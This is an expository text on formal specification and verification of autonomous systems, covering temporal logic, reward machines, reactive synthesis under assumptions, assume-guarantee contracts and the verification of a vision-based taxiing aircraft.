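In cars and aircraft, signals such as speed, distance and angle vary continuously. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces atomic propositions with inequalities over these signals and attaches a time window to each temporal operator. For example, G[0,4](distance > 2) requires a car to stay more than 2 metres from a pedestrian for the next four seconds, and F[0,4](speed < 1) requires it to slow below 1 metre per second at some moment in that time.

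STL also has a robustness value, which measures the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates a formula. The value is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For "distance > 2", the value is the distance minus 2, and for "speed < 1" it is 1 minus the speed. Negation reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the smallest value in the time window and "eventually" the largest.

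Suppose that a car's distances at one-second intervals are 5, 3.5, 2.6, 3 and 4 metres. The margins above the 2-metre minimum are 3, 1.5, 0.6, 1 and 2, so the distance clause has robustness 0.6, the smallest margin. Every distance reading could be wrong by any amount less than 0.6 metres without changing the verdict. If the speeds are 8, 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.7 metres per second, the largest margin below the limit of 1 metre per second is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the speed clause has robustness 0.5. The two clauses together have robustness 0.5, the smaller of the two values.

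That last comparison is between metres and metres per second. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the limit becomes 3.6 and the lowest speed 1.8, so the speed margin is 1.8 and the combined robustness rises to 0.6, even though the car's driving is unchanged. Changing the units can change the size of a robustness value but not its sign, so an auditor who compares two cars by this number needs to know how the designer scaled each signal.

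### Automata that pay out rewards

A reward machine combines an automaton with a reward function. Like a DFA, it has a finite set of states, a starting state and a transition function, but it outputs a reward at each transition instead of accepting or rejecting at the end. A discount reduces the weight of later rewards, as usual.

With the robot's five states, a designer could give a reward of 10 for the step from "dry, uncharged" to "dry, charged" and 0 for every other step. A robot that reaches the charger wet gets no reward, so the machine captures the part of the water rule that a score based only on the charger tile would miss. An auditor can read the conditions for each reward from the diagram. But the designer still chooses the numbers, so the auditor has to check whether a lava penalty is large enough for each map.

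### What these languages cannot express

LTL cannot count in cycles. Yalcinkaya and colleagues give the example of toggling a light switch an even number of times, a goal that LTL cannot express on finite traces. A two-state DFA can express it by switching between "even" and "odd" with each toggle. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that temporal logic cannot express some properties that are easy to write as regular expressions.

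The gap can affect ordinary maintenance rules. Suppose a robot must have an inspection at every even-numbered charge and may also have inspections at other charges. A DFA needs three states for this: an even number of charges so far, an odd number, and failed. No LTL formula over "charge" and "inspect" is equivalent to this rule.

An auditor can test whether a temporal logic formula can express the same goal as a given automaton. Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993), in *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic*, proved an exact algebraic test for finite traces. A formula exists exactly when repeating any input sequence, from any starting state of the smallest DFA, eventually leaves the DFA in the same state after every repetition. An automaton that tracks whether the number of toggles is even or odd fails this test, because repeated toggles keep switching it between two states. De Giacomo and Vardi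 introduced a richer logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which can express any goal a DFA can and requires essentially no extra computation.

DFAs accept or reject only finite traces, so a goal such as "keep returning to the charger forever" needs a Büchi automaton or a similar automaton that reads infinite traces.

Neither LTL nor a DFA directly expresses averages. Checking that a taxi's mean waiting time is below three minutes requires a running total that can grow without bound, which a finite set of states cannot store. They also do not express attitudes to risk. The requirement that at most one journey in a million ends in a collision is a condition on a policy and its environment, so no single trace can satisfy or violate it.

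Requirements that compare traces cause a similar problem, because a set of acceptable traces cannot express them. A regulator may want a car to brake as early for a pedestrian in dark clothes as for one in light clothes. Checking this requires comparing two traces, either of which could be acceptable by itself.

### Formulas and rewards compared

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 languages for stating objectives by how they rank policies. LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying a formula, and a reward function ranks them by expected discounted reward. One language can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Their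 basic reward function is Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the latest transition.

Rewards can express some rankings that LTL cannot. Suppose three deterministic routes take the robot to a charger in two, four and ten steps. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.9, their values are 8.10, 6.56 and 3.49. An LTL formula gives each route a 1 or a 0, so at least two must tie. A five-step deadline would separate the ten-step route from the others but leave the two shorter ones equal. This limit matters to a passenger who wants the fastest acceptable route, but not to an auditor who only wants to know what is forbidden.

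LTL can also express rankings that Markov rewards cannot. Subramani and colleagues adapt a proof by Abel and colleagues about an "exclusive or" task. For example, a warehouse robot driving round a loop with two junctions might be required to keep left at both or right at both. The formula G(left) ∨ G(right) expresses this requirement. A Markov reward scores each junction separately, so the values of "left, left" and "right, right" add up to the same total as the values of "left, right" and "right, left". No Markov reward can therefore rank both consistent policies above both mixed ones. A reward machine can do so by recording which side the robot chose first.

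Reward machines are also limited because a tiny change in a policy can change its expected discounted reward only slightly. The probability of satisfying an LTL formula can instead jump from 1 to 0. For example, a robot might enter lava with probability ε at every step, forever. If ε is zero, the robot satisfies G(¬lava), which means "never enter lava", with certainty. If ε is positive, it will almost surely enter lava eventually, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. Ranked by this probability, all policies with positive ε are equal, and the policy with ε = 0 is above them. No reward machine can produce this ranking, because expected discounted reward changes continuously with ε, so if it is the same for every positive ε, it must have that same value at zero.

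A regulator probably would not want this extra power. On an infinite trace, a robot that errs on average once in a million steps scores no better under the formula than one that errs every other step. If the rule covers only the first 1,000 steps, the first robot satisfies it with probability 99.9 per cent and the second almost never does. This is a practical reason to write safety rules for runs of a stated length.

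Long-run average reward has the opposite weakness, because events that happen only early in a run don't affect it. A robot that crosses lava in its first minute and then works perfectly can score as well as one that never touched lava. LTL and discounted rewards can both distinguish these robots.

Methods that give each trace a number and average the results, including LTL, cannot express some objectives. One example is the threshold "succeed with probability at least 0.5, and treat anything above that as equally good". Any method that rewards success on each trace ranks a higher probability of success as better, even above the threshold. Safety targets are often thresholds, so a regulator would have to state the threshold alongside the formula.

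Subramani and colleagues found that LTL, reward machines, long-run averages and two other methods can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. A few of the 17 methods they compared can express everything the less expressive ones can, but the researchers suspect that none of these few is practical to optimise in general. Their results are for policies that choose actions from the present state alone, and many, but not all, carry over to policies with memory. The charging robot's policy is of the first kind only if "wet" is part of its state.

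## Writing down what the system assumes

The charging robot's formula covers what the robot must do, but not the conditions it relies on. Suppose two companies file this formula with a regulator. One designed its controller for a floor that never floods, and the other for a basement that floods every winter. An auditor who compares the formulas will not see this difference.

Designers can separate assumptions from guarantees by writing the specification as an implication, A → G, which means "if the assumptions A hold, then the guarantees G hold". An implication is false only when A is true and G is false, so a trace that breaks an assumption satisfies the specification whatever the robot does. If a company updates its robot, and version 2 keeps the old guarantees but adds the assumption that the floor never floods, the new specification permits everything the old one did and also any behaviour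 on a flooded floor. An auditor can detect this by comparing the two specifications, but only if the company has filed its assumptions as well as its guarantees.

### A game between system and environment

The robot can't choose whether the floor floods, so its designer needs to know more than whether some trace satisfies the specification. The designer divides the atomic propositions into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. At every step the environment sets the inputs, then the system reads them and sets the outputs. Repeating this forever produces a trace, and the system wins if the trace satisfies the specification.

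A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's next move from the moves so far. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every possible sequence of inputs. Reactive synthesis constructs such a strategy automatically, and the strategy then serves as the controller. Synthesis models the environment as an opponent, without assuming that it is hostile, because a controller that wins against every sequence of inputs also works for the one that actually occurs.

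According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), two early attempts at synthesis ignored this opponent. They checked only whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it. "Eventually charge" passes that check because the robot can charge if the floor happens to be dry, but it is unrealizable if the environment can always keep the robot from charging. Engineers call the environment's winning strategy a counterstrategy, and designers can use it to find out which assumption is missing.

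### The flooding floor

The charging robot is in a room with only a drying tile and a charger, side by side, so it can reach either in one step. The whole floor may flood at any step, leaving the robot in water wherever it stands. The dryer never works when the floor is flooded, and it may lack power when the floor is clear. A step is "ready" if the dryer works at that step. At each step, the environment determines whether the floor floods and whether the dryer works, and then the robot moves. The robot must charge at some point and must never charge while wet.

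Without any assumptions, this goal is unrealizable, because the environment can flood the floor at every step.

Suppose the designer now assumes G F(ready), which means that the dryer works infinitely often. The environment can still win by flooding the floor at every odd step and making every even step ready. This satisfies the assumption, but the robot never charges. At each ready step it is wet from the step before, so it can dry off but cannot charge, and the floor floods again at the next step.

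This counterstrategy works because nothing keeps the floor clear between drying and charging. The designer could add the assumption that flooding eventually stops for good, F G(¬flood). After the last flood, the dryer would work at some step, and the robot could dry off and charge. But the robot can manage with less:

G F(ready ∧ X ¬flood)

In English, infinitely often the dryer works and the floor stays clear for the next step. The robot wins by waiting on the drying tile and moving to the charger whenever the floor is still clear one step after drying.

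The clear step has to come right after drying. It would not be enough to assume separately that the dryer works infinitely often and that the floor stays clear for two steps in a row infinitely often, because the power could be off during every such clear spell. If the charger were five steps from the dryer, the floor would have to stay clear for five steps after drying. The assumption therefore depends on the building, and an auditor can check it against a floor plan and a record of past floods.

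### A fragment of LTL that is easier to solve

Synthesis from full LTL takes time polynomial in the number of states but doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) explains. The second cost comes from turning the formula into a deterministic automaton. According to Bloem and colleagues (2011), this cost gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable". They showed how to avoid it for a fragment of LTL called General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), whose formulas have this shape:

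(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

The formulas p₁ to pₘ are assumptions, and q₁ to qₙ are guarantees. None of them contains a temporal operator. The designer can also restrict the starting state and the moves available to each player.

The flood example can be rewritten in GR(1) form. One bit of memory records whether the robot has ever charged. Since the bit never switches back, "eventually charge" is the same as "the bit is on infinitely often". A second bit records whether the robot is wet, which turns the water rule into a restriction on the robot's moves. The assumption contains a "next", so the designer has to restate it as "infinitely often, the floor is clear now and the dryer worked one step ago", which takes a third bit. The stronger assumption that flooding stops for good has no GR(1) form.

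Solving a GR(1) game takes on the order of m × n × N² symbolic steps, where N is the number of states and each symbolic step processes a whole set of states at once. The flood game has six yes-or-no variables (flood, ready, the robot's position and the three memory bits), so N is 2⁶ = 64 and N² is 4,096. This approach avoids the double exponential because the designer supplies small deterministic automata, so no program has to derive them from a long formula. But N doubles with each added variable, and thirty variables give about a billion states.

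In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) use this fragment to control mobile robots. They divide the floor plan into polygons and assign a proposition to each polygon, each robot action and each yes-or-no sensor. A user can then specify tasks such as "if you see Mika, go to room 3, otherwise stay where you are". The specification requires the desired behaviour only if the assumptions about the sensors hold. A program turns the specification into an automaton that switches between simpler motion controllers. If the program cannot guarantee the task, it produces no controller, which alerts the user to a problem in the task description.

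In their experience, most robot tasks fit the fragment. But the method also relies on perfect sensors and a fully known map. These assumptions are important to an auditor, and they are in the paper's text but not in the formula.

### Winning by breaking the assumption

Suppose the designer of the flood example had written the assumption as G F(dry), using the existing proposition "the robot is on a drying tile". The robot controls whether this assumption is true, even though it looks much like the assumption that the dryer works infinitely often. A robot that never visits a drying tile makes the assumption false and so satisfies the implication. It may then sit in a corner forever or even charge while wet, and a verifier would correctly report that it meets its specification.

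If a system only has to meet its goal when an assumption holds, it can satisfy that requirement by making the assumption false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one near the end of the match. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a small example. If a designer assumes that the system's own output will eventually switch on, the goal φ becomes "the output stays off forever, or φ", which the system can satisfy by never switching the output on.

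GR(1) synthesis partly prevents this by using a stricter form of the implication. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption, so the robot may no longer charge while wet. It may still sit in a corner forever, because failing to charge breaks only a liveness guarantee.

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) instead uses an assumption to restrict which environment strategies the agent considers possible. G F(dry) still doesn't work as an assumption, because no environment strategy can ensure that the robot visits the drying tile. The set of possible strategies is therefore empty, and every controller wins by default. Anand, Mallik and colleagues give a similar example in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023).

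A more reliable remedy is to allow only assumptions that the environment can keep no matter what the system does. A program can test this by swapping the players' roles and checking whether the assumption is realizable for the environment. G F(dry) fails the test, while G F(ready ∧ X ¬flood) passes because the robot cannot influence floods or power. Bloem and colleagues (2014) consider the condition rather strong, and it excludes some sensible assumptions. A car's designer may reasonably assume that the vehicle behind will keep its distance, but the driver behind cannot guarantee this if the car in front may brake suddenly at any time.

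Designers can instead change how synthesis ranks outcomes. The table shows three scoring schemes from Bloem and colleagues (2014). Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
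| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain implication, a robot that makes its own assumption false scores as well as one that does its job. Under the cooperative scheme, making the assumption false is the worst outcome. This scheme suits settings that include other machines or people with jobs of their own, whose failures also count as failures of the whole system.

### When the assumption turns out to be false

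An assumption may also fail through no fault of the system. Bloem and colleagues (2014) imagine a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the specification no longer requires the controller to meet its goals, so it may stop serving planes altogether. This matters for search and rescue because assumptions are most likely to fail at a disaster site. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) states that its controllers may violate their goals if the environment violates the assumptions.

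Several methods make a controller less brittle. Error-resilient synthesis aims to produce controllers that keep their guarantees despite some violations of their assumptions. For example, a "k-resilient" controller tolerates up to k violations of its safety assumptions, and can tolerate up to k more after a violation-free period long enough for it to recover. Robust synthesis lets a controller violate its guarantees, but only in proportion to how badly the assumptions fail. If one more plane arrives than a robust flight controller assumed, it might respond a little more slowly or turn the extra plane away.

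Real environments rarely behave like the worst possible opponent. Suppose the robot's floor floods at each step with probability 1/2, independently of other steps, and the dryer works whenever the floor is clear. The robot then has a better than 98 per cent chance of charging within 20 steps, even though its goal is unrealizable without assumptions. Bloem and colleagues (2014) describe a controller for planes and cars that compares the environment's behaviour with the counterstrategy and calls a human operator, some steps before a possible failure, only if the two match. In the robot's case, it would call if a flood followed every drying, but not if floods were scattered.

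A program that monitors the run cannot report a broken liveness assumption unless the designer adds a deadline, for example that at least once an hour the dryer works and the floor stays clear for the next step. But the deadline makes the assumption stronger, so it will be false more often, and the robot's guarantee will lapse more often.

*Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction* (Reinecke and Schupp, 2026) proposes a way to restore a guarantee after a monitor reports a violation. A component works out how far its assumption can be relaxed and sends the result to whatever controls the relevant quantity. In the paper's example, one wind turbine stands in front of another and reduces the wind speed reaching it by 30 per cent. The rear turbine produces 4.76 units of energy, short of its target of at least 6. It calculates that the reduction must be at most 2/17, or about 12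 per cent, to meet the target, and sends the front turbine a request for that limit. The method is a proof of concept and requires an exact model of how the neighbour affects the component.

All of these methods start from written assumptions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues think the biggest obstacle to certifying a system is making sure that the assumptions from earlier stages of its engineering agree with the formal model.

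### Computing the missing assumption

A program can also work out assumptions that would make an unrealizable goal realizable. Chatterjee and colleagues wanted assumptions that restrict the environment as little as possible, but there may be no single best one. Suppose a room has a charger at each end, and each may have power for only one step. The robot can guarantee success if a particular charger, east or west, is assumed to have power at some point, because it can wait there. Assuming only that one or the other will have power is not enough, because the robot may wait at the wrong one.

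Anand and colleagues instead compute what they call "adequately permissive" assumptions, which meet three conditions:

- **Sufficient:** under the assumption, the system can win from every position where it could win with the environment's full cooperation.
- **Implementable:** the environment can keep the assumption whatever the system does.
- **Permissive:** every trace that satisfies the goal also satisfies the assumption.

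The flood assumption G F(ready ∧ X ¬flood) meets the first two conditions but fails the third. If the robot charges early and the floor then stays flooded forever, the robot has met its goal but the assumption is false. A drainage contractor who had to guarantee the assumption would therefore have to keep clearing the floor long after the robot had finished.

An assumption that meets all three conditions has two parts. If the robot is wet and uncharged infinitely often, then on infinitely many of those occasions the dryer works at the next step. If the robot has just dried off and is still uncharged infinitely often, then on infinitely many of those occasions the floor stays clear for the next step. Neither part restricts the environment once the robot has charged. Both fit the pattern Anand and colleagues call a "live group": if play keeps returning to certain positions, the environment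 must keep making one of certain moves from them. Their other basic patterns forbid a move altogether or allow it only finitely often.

They prove that these patterns, with some live groups made conditional, are enough for every goal expressible in LTL. Once the goal has been converted into a game in a standard form with n positions, their algorithm runs in time at most proportional to n⁴. Converting a long LTL formula into that form can still take a great deal of computation. Finding the smallest possible set of liveness assumptions is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The resulting assumptions describe moves in a game, so somebody has to translate them into statements about floors and dryers before an auditor can judge whether they are true.

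A more recent doctoral thesis, *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026), applies such assumptions to robots that work near people. A designer might assume that workers never enter a robot's workspace while it is operating, which makes synthesis easier but rules out many harmless visits. Nayak's robot adapts to what the person does and asks for cooperation only when it cannot otherwise guarantee progress. Nayak tested the method in simulation and on a real robotic arm.

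## Combining specifications and components

Premise 3 is that people can combine formal statements and check the parts separately. A designer may want to combine several goals for one system, or several components that each have their own goal. Combining goals is simple and keeps every rule intact, but combining components takes more care because one component's assumptions may depend on what another does.

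### Joining the robot's three rules

Each of the charging robot's rules has a small automaton:

| Rule | States | Accepting state |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch lava | clean, burnt | clean |
| Reach a charger | uncharged, charged | charged |
| Dry off before charging | dry, wet, broken | dry |

The automaton for the water rule moves from "dry" to "wet" when the robot reaches water, and back to "dry" when it reaches a drying tile. If the robot reaches a charger while wet, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there.

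A product automaton runs all three automata in parallel on the same trace. Each of its states combines one state from each automaton, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, and it accepts only if all three accept. After "water, charger", for example, it is in "clean, charged, broken" and rejects. Eight of the twelve states include "burnt" or "broken", and no continuation from any of them leads to acceptance, so minimising the automaton merges them into a single "failed" state. The other four, which combine "dry" or "wet" with "charged" or "uncharged", remain separate, giving the five-state automaton for the robot's whole goal.

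The product accepts a trace exactly when every rule does, so adding a rule never relaxes an old one. An auditor with a log can run the three small automata separately without building the product. This matters more with more rules, since the product of ten three-state automata could have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. A verifier can also check the rules one at a time against the same model. If an update changes only the water rule, and the new version permits nothing the old one forbade, the whole goal permits nothing new.

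Checking the rules separately does not show that the robot can meet them together. In the room where water surrounds the only charger, the robot can obey either rule alone, but it cannot both reach the charger and dry off first. A similar problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. If one policy satisfies each of two rules with probability 0.95, it satisfies both with probability at least 0.90. But if each figure comes from a different policy, we can infer very little about how well any single policy can satisfy both rules.

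### Adding rewards instead

Suppose a designer rewards a robot with 10 for charging, then adds a penalty of 5 for charging while wet, using one bit of memory to record wetness. With a discount of 0.9, a two-step route through water to the charger is worth (10 − 5) × 0.9² = 4.05. A route that includes the drying tile takes ten steps and is worth 3.49, so the robot charges wet. The penalty works alone because the robot then has no reason to charge wet, but it fails when added to the charging reward. If the designer instead combines the two rules by conjunction, the wet route scores 0 however short it is.

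A penalty of 10 would fix this case, but the designer must recheck the numbers whenever somebody adds another reward. The more principled methods for combining learned rewards only limit how far the result falls short of optimising both rewards, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues noted in 2017, so a robot using them could still enter lava.

The researchers tested the alternative on the charging robot. The robot's program already contained the goal "recharge and avoid lava" but not the water rule, which a human operator conveyed through five demonstrations. An algorithm searched 930 candidate rules about the four tile colours, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". It favoured rules that the demonstrations satisfied far more often than random actions would. After about 95 seconds it selected a rule that translates as "if the robot is on a charger and has ever been in water,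 it has not been in water since it last visited a drying tile". This means the same as the W version of the water rule. The researchers joined it to the existing goal with "and", and report that some routes satisfy the combined goal.

The experiment shows that an algorithm can recover a missing rule in one small grid world when the list of candidates contains it. The combined goal preserves both parts by the definition of "and", so that claim needed no experiment. The researchers argued that if separate rewards for the two tasks were added together, the behaviour would vary wildly with the scale of each reward and the discount, but they did not test this by training the rewards and adding them.

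### Ranking rules that conflict

Conjunction gives no guidance when a system cannot obey every rule. For example, a car passing a badly parked van beside a solid double white line might have room for a gap of only 0.4 metres if it stays behind the line. To keep the advised gap of 1 metre, it would have to cross the line by 0.6 metres. The conjunction of the two rules gives both traces a score of 0.

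Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to rank rules in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a trace violates it, with 0 for no violation, and the designer ranks some rules above others. One trace is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The car should squeeze past if the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule to keep a gap, and cross the line if the ranking is reversed. If the designer leaves the two rules unranked, neither trace is better and the manufacturer may choose.

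A regulator can read such a ranking and object to it, which is much harder with a set of reward weights. Rulebooks also keep some of the benefit of conjunction, because a new rule at the bottom of the ranking cannot reverse a preference that the older rules already determine. But the ranking is rigid. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule about keeping a gap, the car should pass a van with only five centimetres to spare rather than cross the line at all, unless the designer builds some tolerance into the rule.

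### Joining components

The simplest way to reason about two components is the assume-guarantee rule, which Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply to an aircraft:

- Component M₁ guarantees G whenever A holds.
- Component M₂ guarantees A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee G.

Let M₁ be the charging robot in the room that floods and M₂ the building's drains and power supply. The robot's maker proves that the robot will charge if, infinitely often, the dryer works and the floor stays clear for the next step. The building's operator proves that the building meets this condition. Neither of them needs a model of the other's product, and the operator can replace the pumps without asking the robot's maker for a new proof.

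The rule requires M₂ to guarantee A without relying on M₁. Suppose instead that two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each promises to move eventually if the other moves eventually. If both stand still forever, both keep their promises, since neither robot's assumption comes true. The two promises therefore don't imply that both robots will move.

Circular reasoning can work for safety properties. Suppose two robots start in opposite halves of a room, and each is guaranteed to stay in its half at every step if the other has stayed in its own half through the previous step. If either robot ever crossed the middle, there would be a first step at which this happened. The other robot would have stayed in its half until then, so the crossing would violate the guarantee. This argument doesn't work for a guarantee that a robot will "eventually" move, because there is no first step at which such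 a guarantee is violated.

One repair is to make one promise unconditional. If the eastern robot moves within ten steps whatever happens, the western robot's assumption is true and the ordinary rule applies. Another repair is to give both robots the same deadline and excuse each one only after the other has missed it. Neither can miss the deadline before it passes, so both must move in time. At a narrow doorway they might move at the same time and collide, so a fixed order of priority seems better.

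### Contracts and the tools that combine them

A contract for a component is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component implements the contract if every trace it produces satisfies "if A, then G". Before combining contracts, designers usually put them into a standard form by replacing G with "G or not A", which leaves the set of valid implementations unchanged.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the usual definitions for contracts in this form. Contract C₂ refines C₁ if A₁ ⊆ A₂ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. C₂ then works in every environment that C₁ does and permits no behaviour that C₁ forbids, so any component that implements C₂ also implements C₁. The composition of C₁ and C₂ has the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ and the assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂). Because of the term not(G₁ ∩ G₂), the environment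 need not rule out traces that the components never produce.

For example, suppose a vehicle's position estimator assumes at least 200 lux of light and guarantees an error of at most 0.5 metres. The steering assumes an error of at most 1 metre and guarantees that the vehicle stays within 1 metre plus that error of the planned path. The estimator's guarantee satisfies the steering's assumption, so together they assume only the 200 lux and guarantee that the vehicle stays within 1.5 metres of the path. An estimator that assumes only 100 lux and guarantees an error of at most 0.3 metres refines the first one and can replace it.

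Designers often know the requirement for the whole system and need to derive one for a missing part. If the vehicle must stay within 1.2 metres of the path and the steering is fixed, the estimator's error may be at most 0.2 metres. An operation called the quotient gives the least demanding contract for the missing part that still ensures the whole system meets its requirement. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) applies this operation to delegation in systems built from AI agents, treating the delegated job as the quotient of the whole task by what the rest of the system provides.

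*Pacti* (2023) introduced a software tool of the same name that computes such results. According to *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024), the tool calculates compositions and quotients and checks refinement for contracts written as linear inequalities, like those in the example. Temporal logic requires different procedures. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) extends the same algebra to GR(1), the fragment of LTL for which synthesis is easier. One step in the calculation removes the internal variables that connect components. It replaces a condition on an internal variable with one that does not mention that variable but still implies the original condition in context. In the vehicle example, "the error is at most 1 metre" becomes "the light is at least 200 lux".

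### An aircraft that taxis itself

*Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) uses contracts to model a small aircraft that drives itself from a gate to the start of a runway. The aircraft must follow the painted centre line, stop before the "hold-short" lines at intersections, and stay below a maximum speed and acceleration. Human pilots use the same airport and nobody may alter it to suit the aircraft, so the aircraft relies on GPS and vision.

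The model has five main components. A route generator chooses a route on a map of the taxiways. A trajectory generator turns the route into paths and speeds, one segment at a time between stops. A trajectory follower sets the throttle, steering and brakes, and a state estimator estimates the aircraft's position. The fifth component is the moving aircraft, which the researchers assume behaves like a simple car.

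They described these components from two viewpoints. The "protocol" view uses temporal logic to specify the order of messages. The system guarantees that every take-off command eventually leads to a "done" signal, provided no new command arrives before the last one is finished. The route generator relies on the lower layers to finish each route eventually. In this view, those layers make no assumptions about the route generator, which avoids the doorway problem.

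The "functional" view uses first-order logic for the data, such as whether a route's links join up. It also adds up position errors. The trajectory follower tolerates a certain difference between the estimated position and the one its car model predicts. If it tolerates 1 metre and the real aircraft may stray 0.3 metres from the model, the estimator may be wrong by at most 0.7 metres. (The contracts use symbols instead of these numbers.)

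If GPS and motion sensors are not accurate enough, a camera and a trained neural network can estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. But nobody can write down which images should produce which distances. Pinto and colleagues therefore represent the network as a component that meets its contract with some probability α in the conditions covered by its tests, and they suggest a lower probability, β, outside those conditions. They give no value for either, and they leave open how to carry the uncertainty up to the requirements for the whole aircraft.

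The paper therefore proves less than its layered design might suggest. It sets up the top-level refinement so that two kinds of automatic tool can check it: OCRA, which checks temporal contracts, and an SMT solver, which decides whether logical formulas can be true together. It does not report the output of either. It also outlines an argument by induction that the design works for any number of hold-short lines. The researchers never formally combined the two views, and they did not aim for a complete set of requirements. They wanted to find out what such a proof still lacks, and they list six needs:

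- a formal way to combine views written in different languages
- libraries of ready-made models for things like maps and trajectories, since modelling is slow and needs experts
- methods for translating a tool's results back into the terms of the original requirements
- contracts that handle probability and other kinds of uncertainty
- standard designs that survive a change of requirements
- contracts that take other contracts as parameters, for abilities that a system uses an unknown number of times

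Changing requirements could be especially difficult for a regulator who wants to review only what has changed. For example, if the aircraft must also avoid unexpected obstacles, it may have to stop halfway along a segment or ask for a new route. A simple "done" signal may no longer be enough, and the designers might have to redo the entire model.

### Putting numbers on the camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) estimated the missing probabilities for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line from a picture of the taxiway. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, they replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network recognised this in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5 per cent. A program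 can combine this table with models of the controller and aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The calculation assumes that the images in service resemble those in the test set.

That assumption matters greatly when lighting varies. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images into bright and dark and analysed two consecutive stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft had a probability of at least 0.9 of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. Its worst-case probability of straying too far was 3.0 per cent in bright light and 55.1 per cent in the dark. Pooling the images gave 30.7 per cent, which greatly overstates the risk in bright light and greatly understates it in the dark.

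Watson and colleagues also apply assume-guarantee reasoning over time. Two consecutive stretches can be combined if the first guarantees the conditions that the second assumes. If they fail with probabilities of at most ε and ε′, the probability that at least one fails is at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′). The bound holds for any order of bright and dark stretches if each preserves the same conditions, but it grows with the number of stretches. If each stretch fails with probability at most 1 per cent, the bound for 100 stretches is about 63 per cent.

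Splitting the problem saved time on long journeys. Analysing 64 bright stretches as a whole took 482 seconds. Analysing the separate scenarios took about 80 seconds and had to be done only once, because the results could be reused for any sequence. For two stretches, analysing the whole was faster, taking 7 seconds.

*ScenicProver* (2025) defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that a trace satisfies "if assumption A, then guarantee G", so a trace that breaks the assumption counts as a success. If a camera's contract assumes daylight and 90 per cent of the traces are at night, the camera scores at least 90 per cent even if it never works. An auditor should therefore also check how often the assumption held.

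### Finding the assumptions

The assume-guarantee rule includes no method for finding the assumption A, and writing assumptions by hand takes time. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes a method that uses L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown automaton from the answers to queries. L* generates a candidate assumption as an automaton, and a model checker tests it. If M₁ can still violate the goal under that assumption, the candidate is too loose. If M₂ can violate the assumption, the program checks whether the trace that violates it would also make M₁ violate the goal. If so, the system has a fault. If not, the candidate was too strict. L* uses each counterexample that doesn't reveal a fault to generate a better candidate.

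For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the assumption directly. They left out the camera and network and started from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far. They then worked backwards to find which sequences of estimates keep it safe. With three position bands and three headings, the controller and aircraft model had 99 states and the assumption had only 7. With 101 position bands, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. A person could study a diagram with 7 states, but probably not one with 301.

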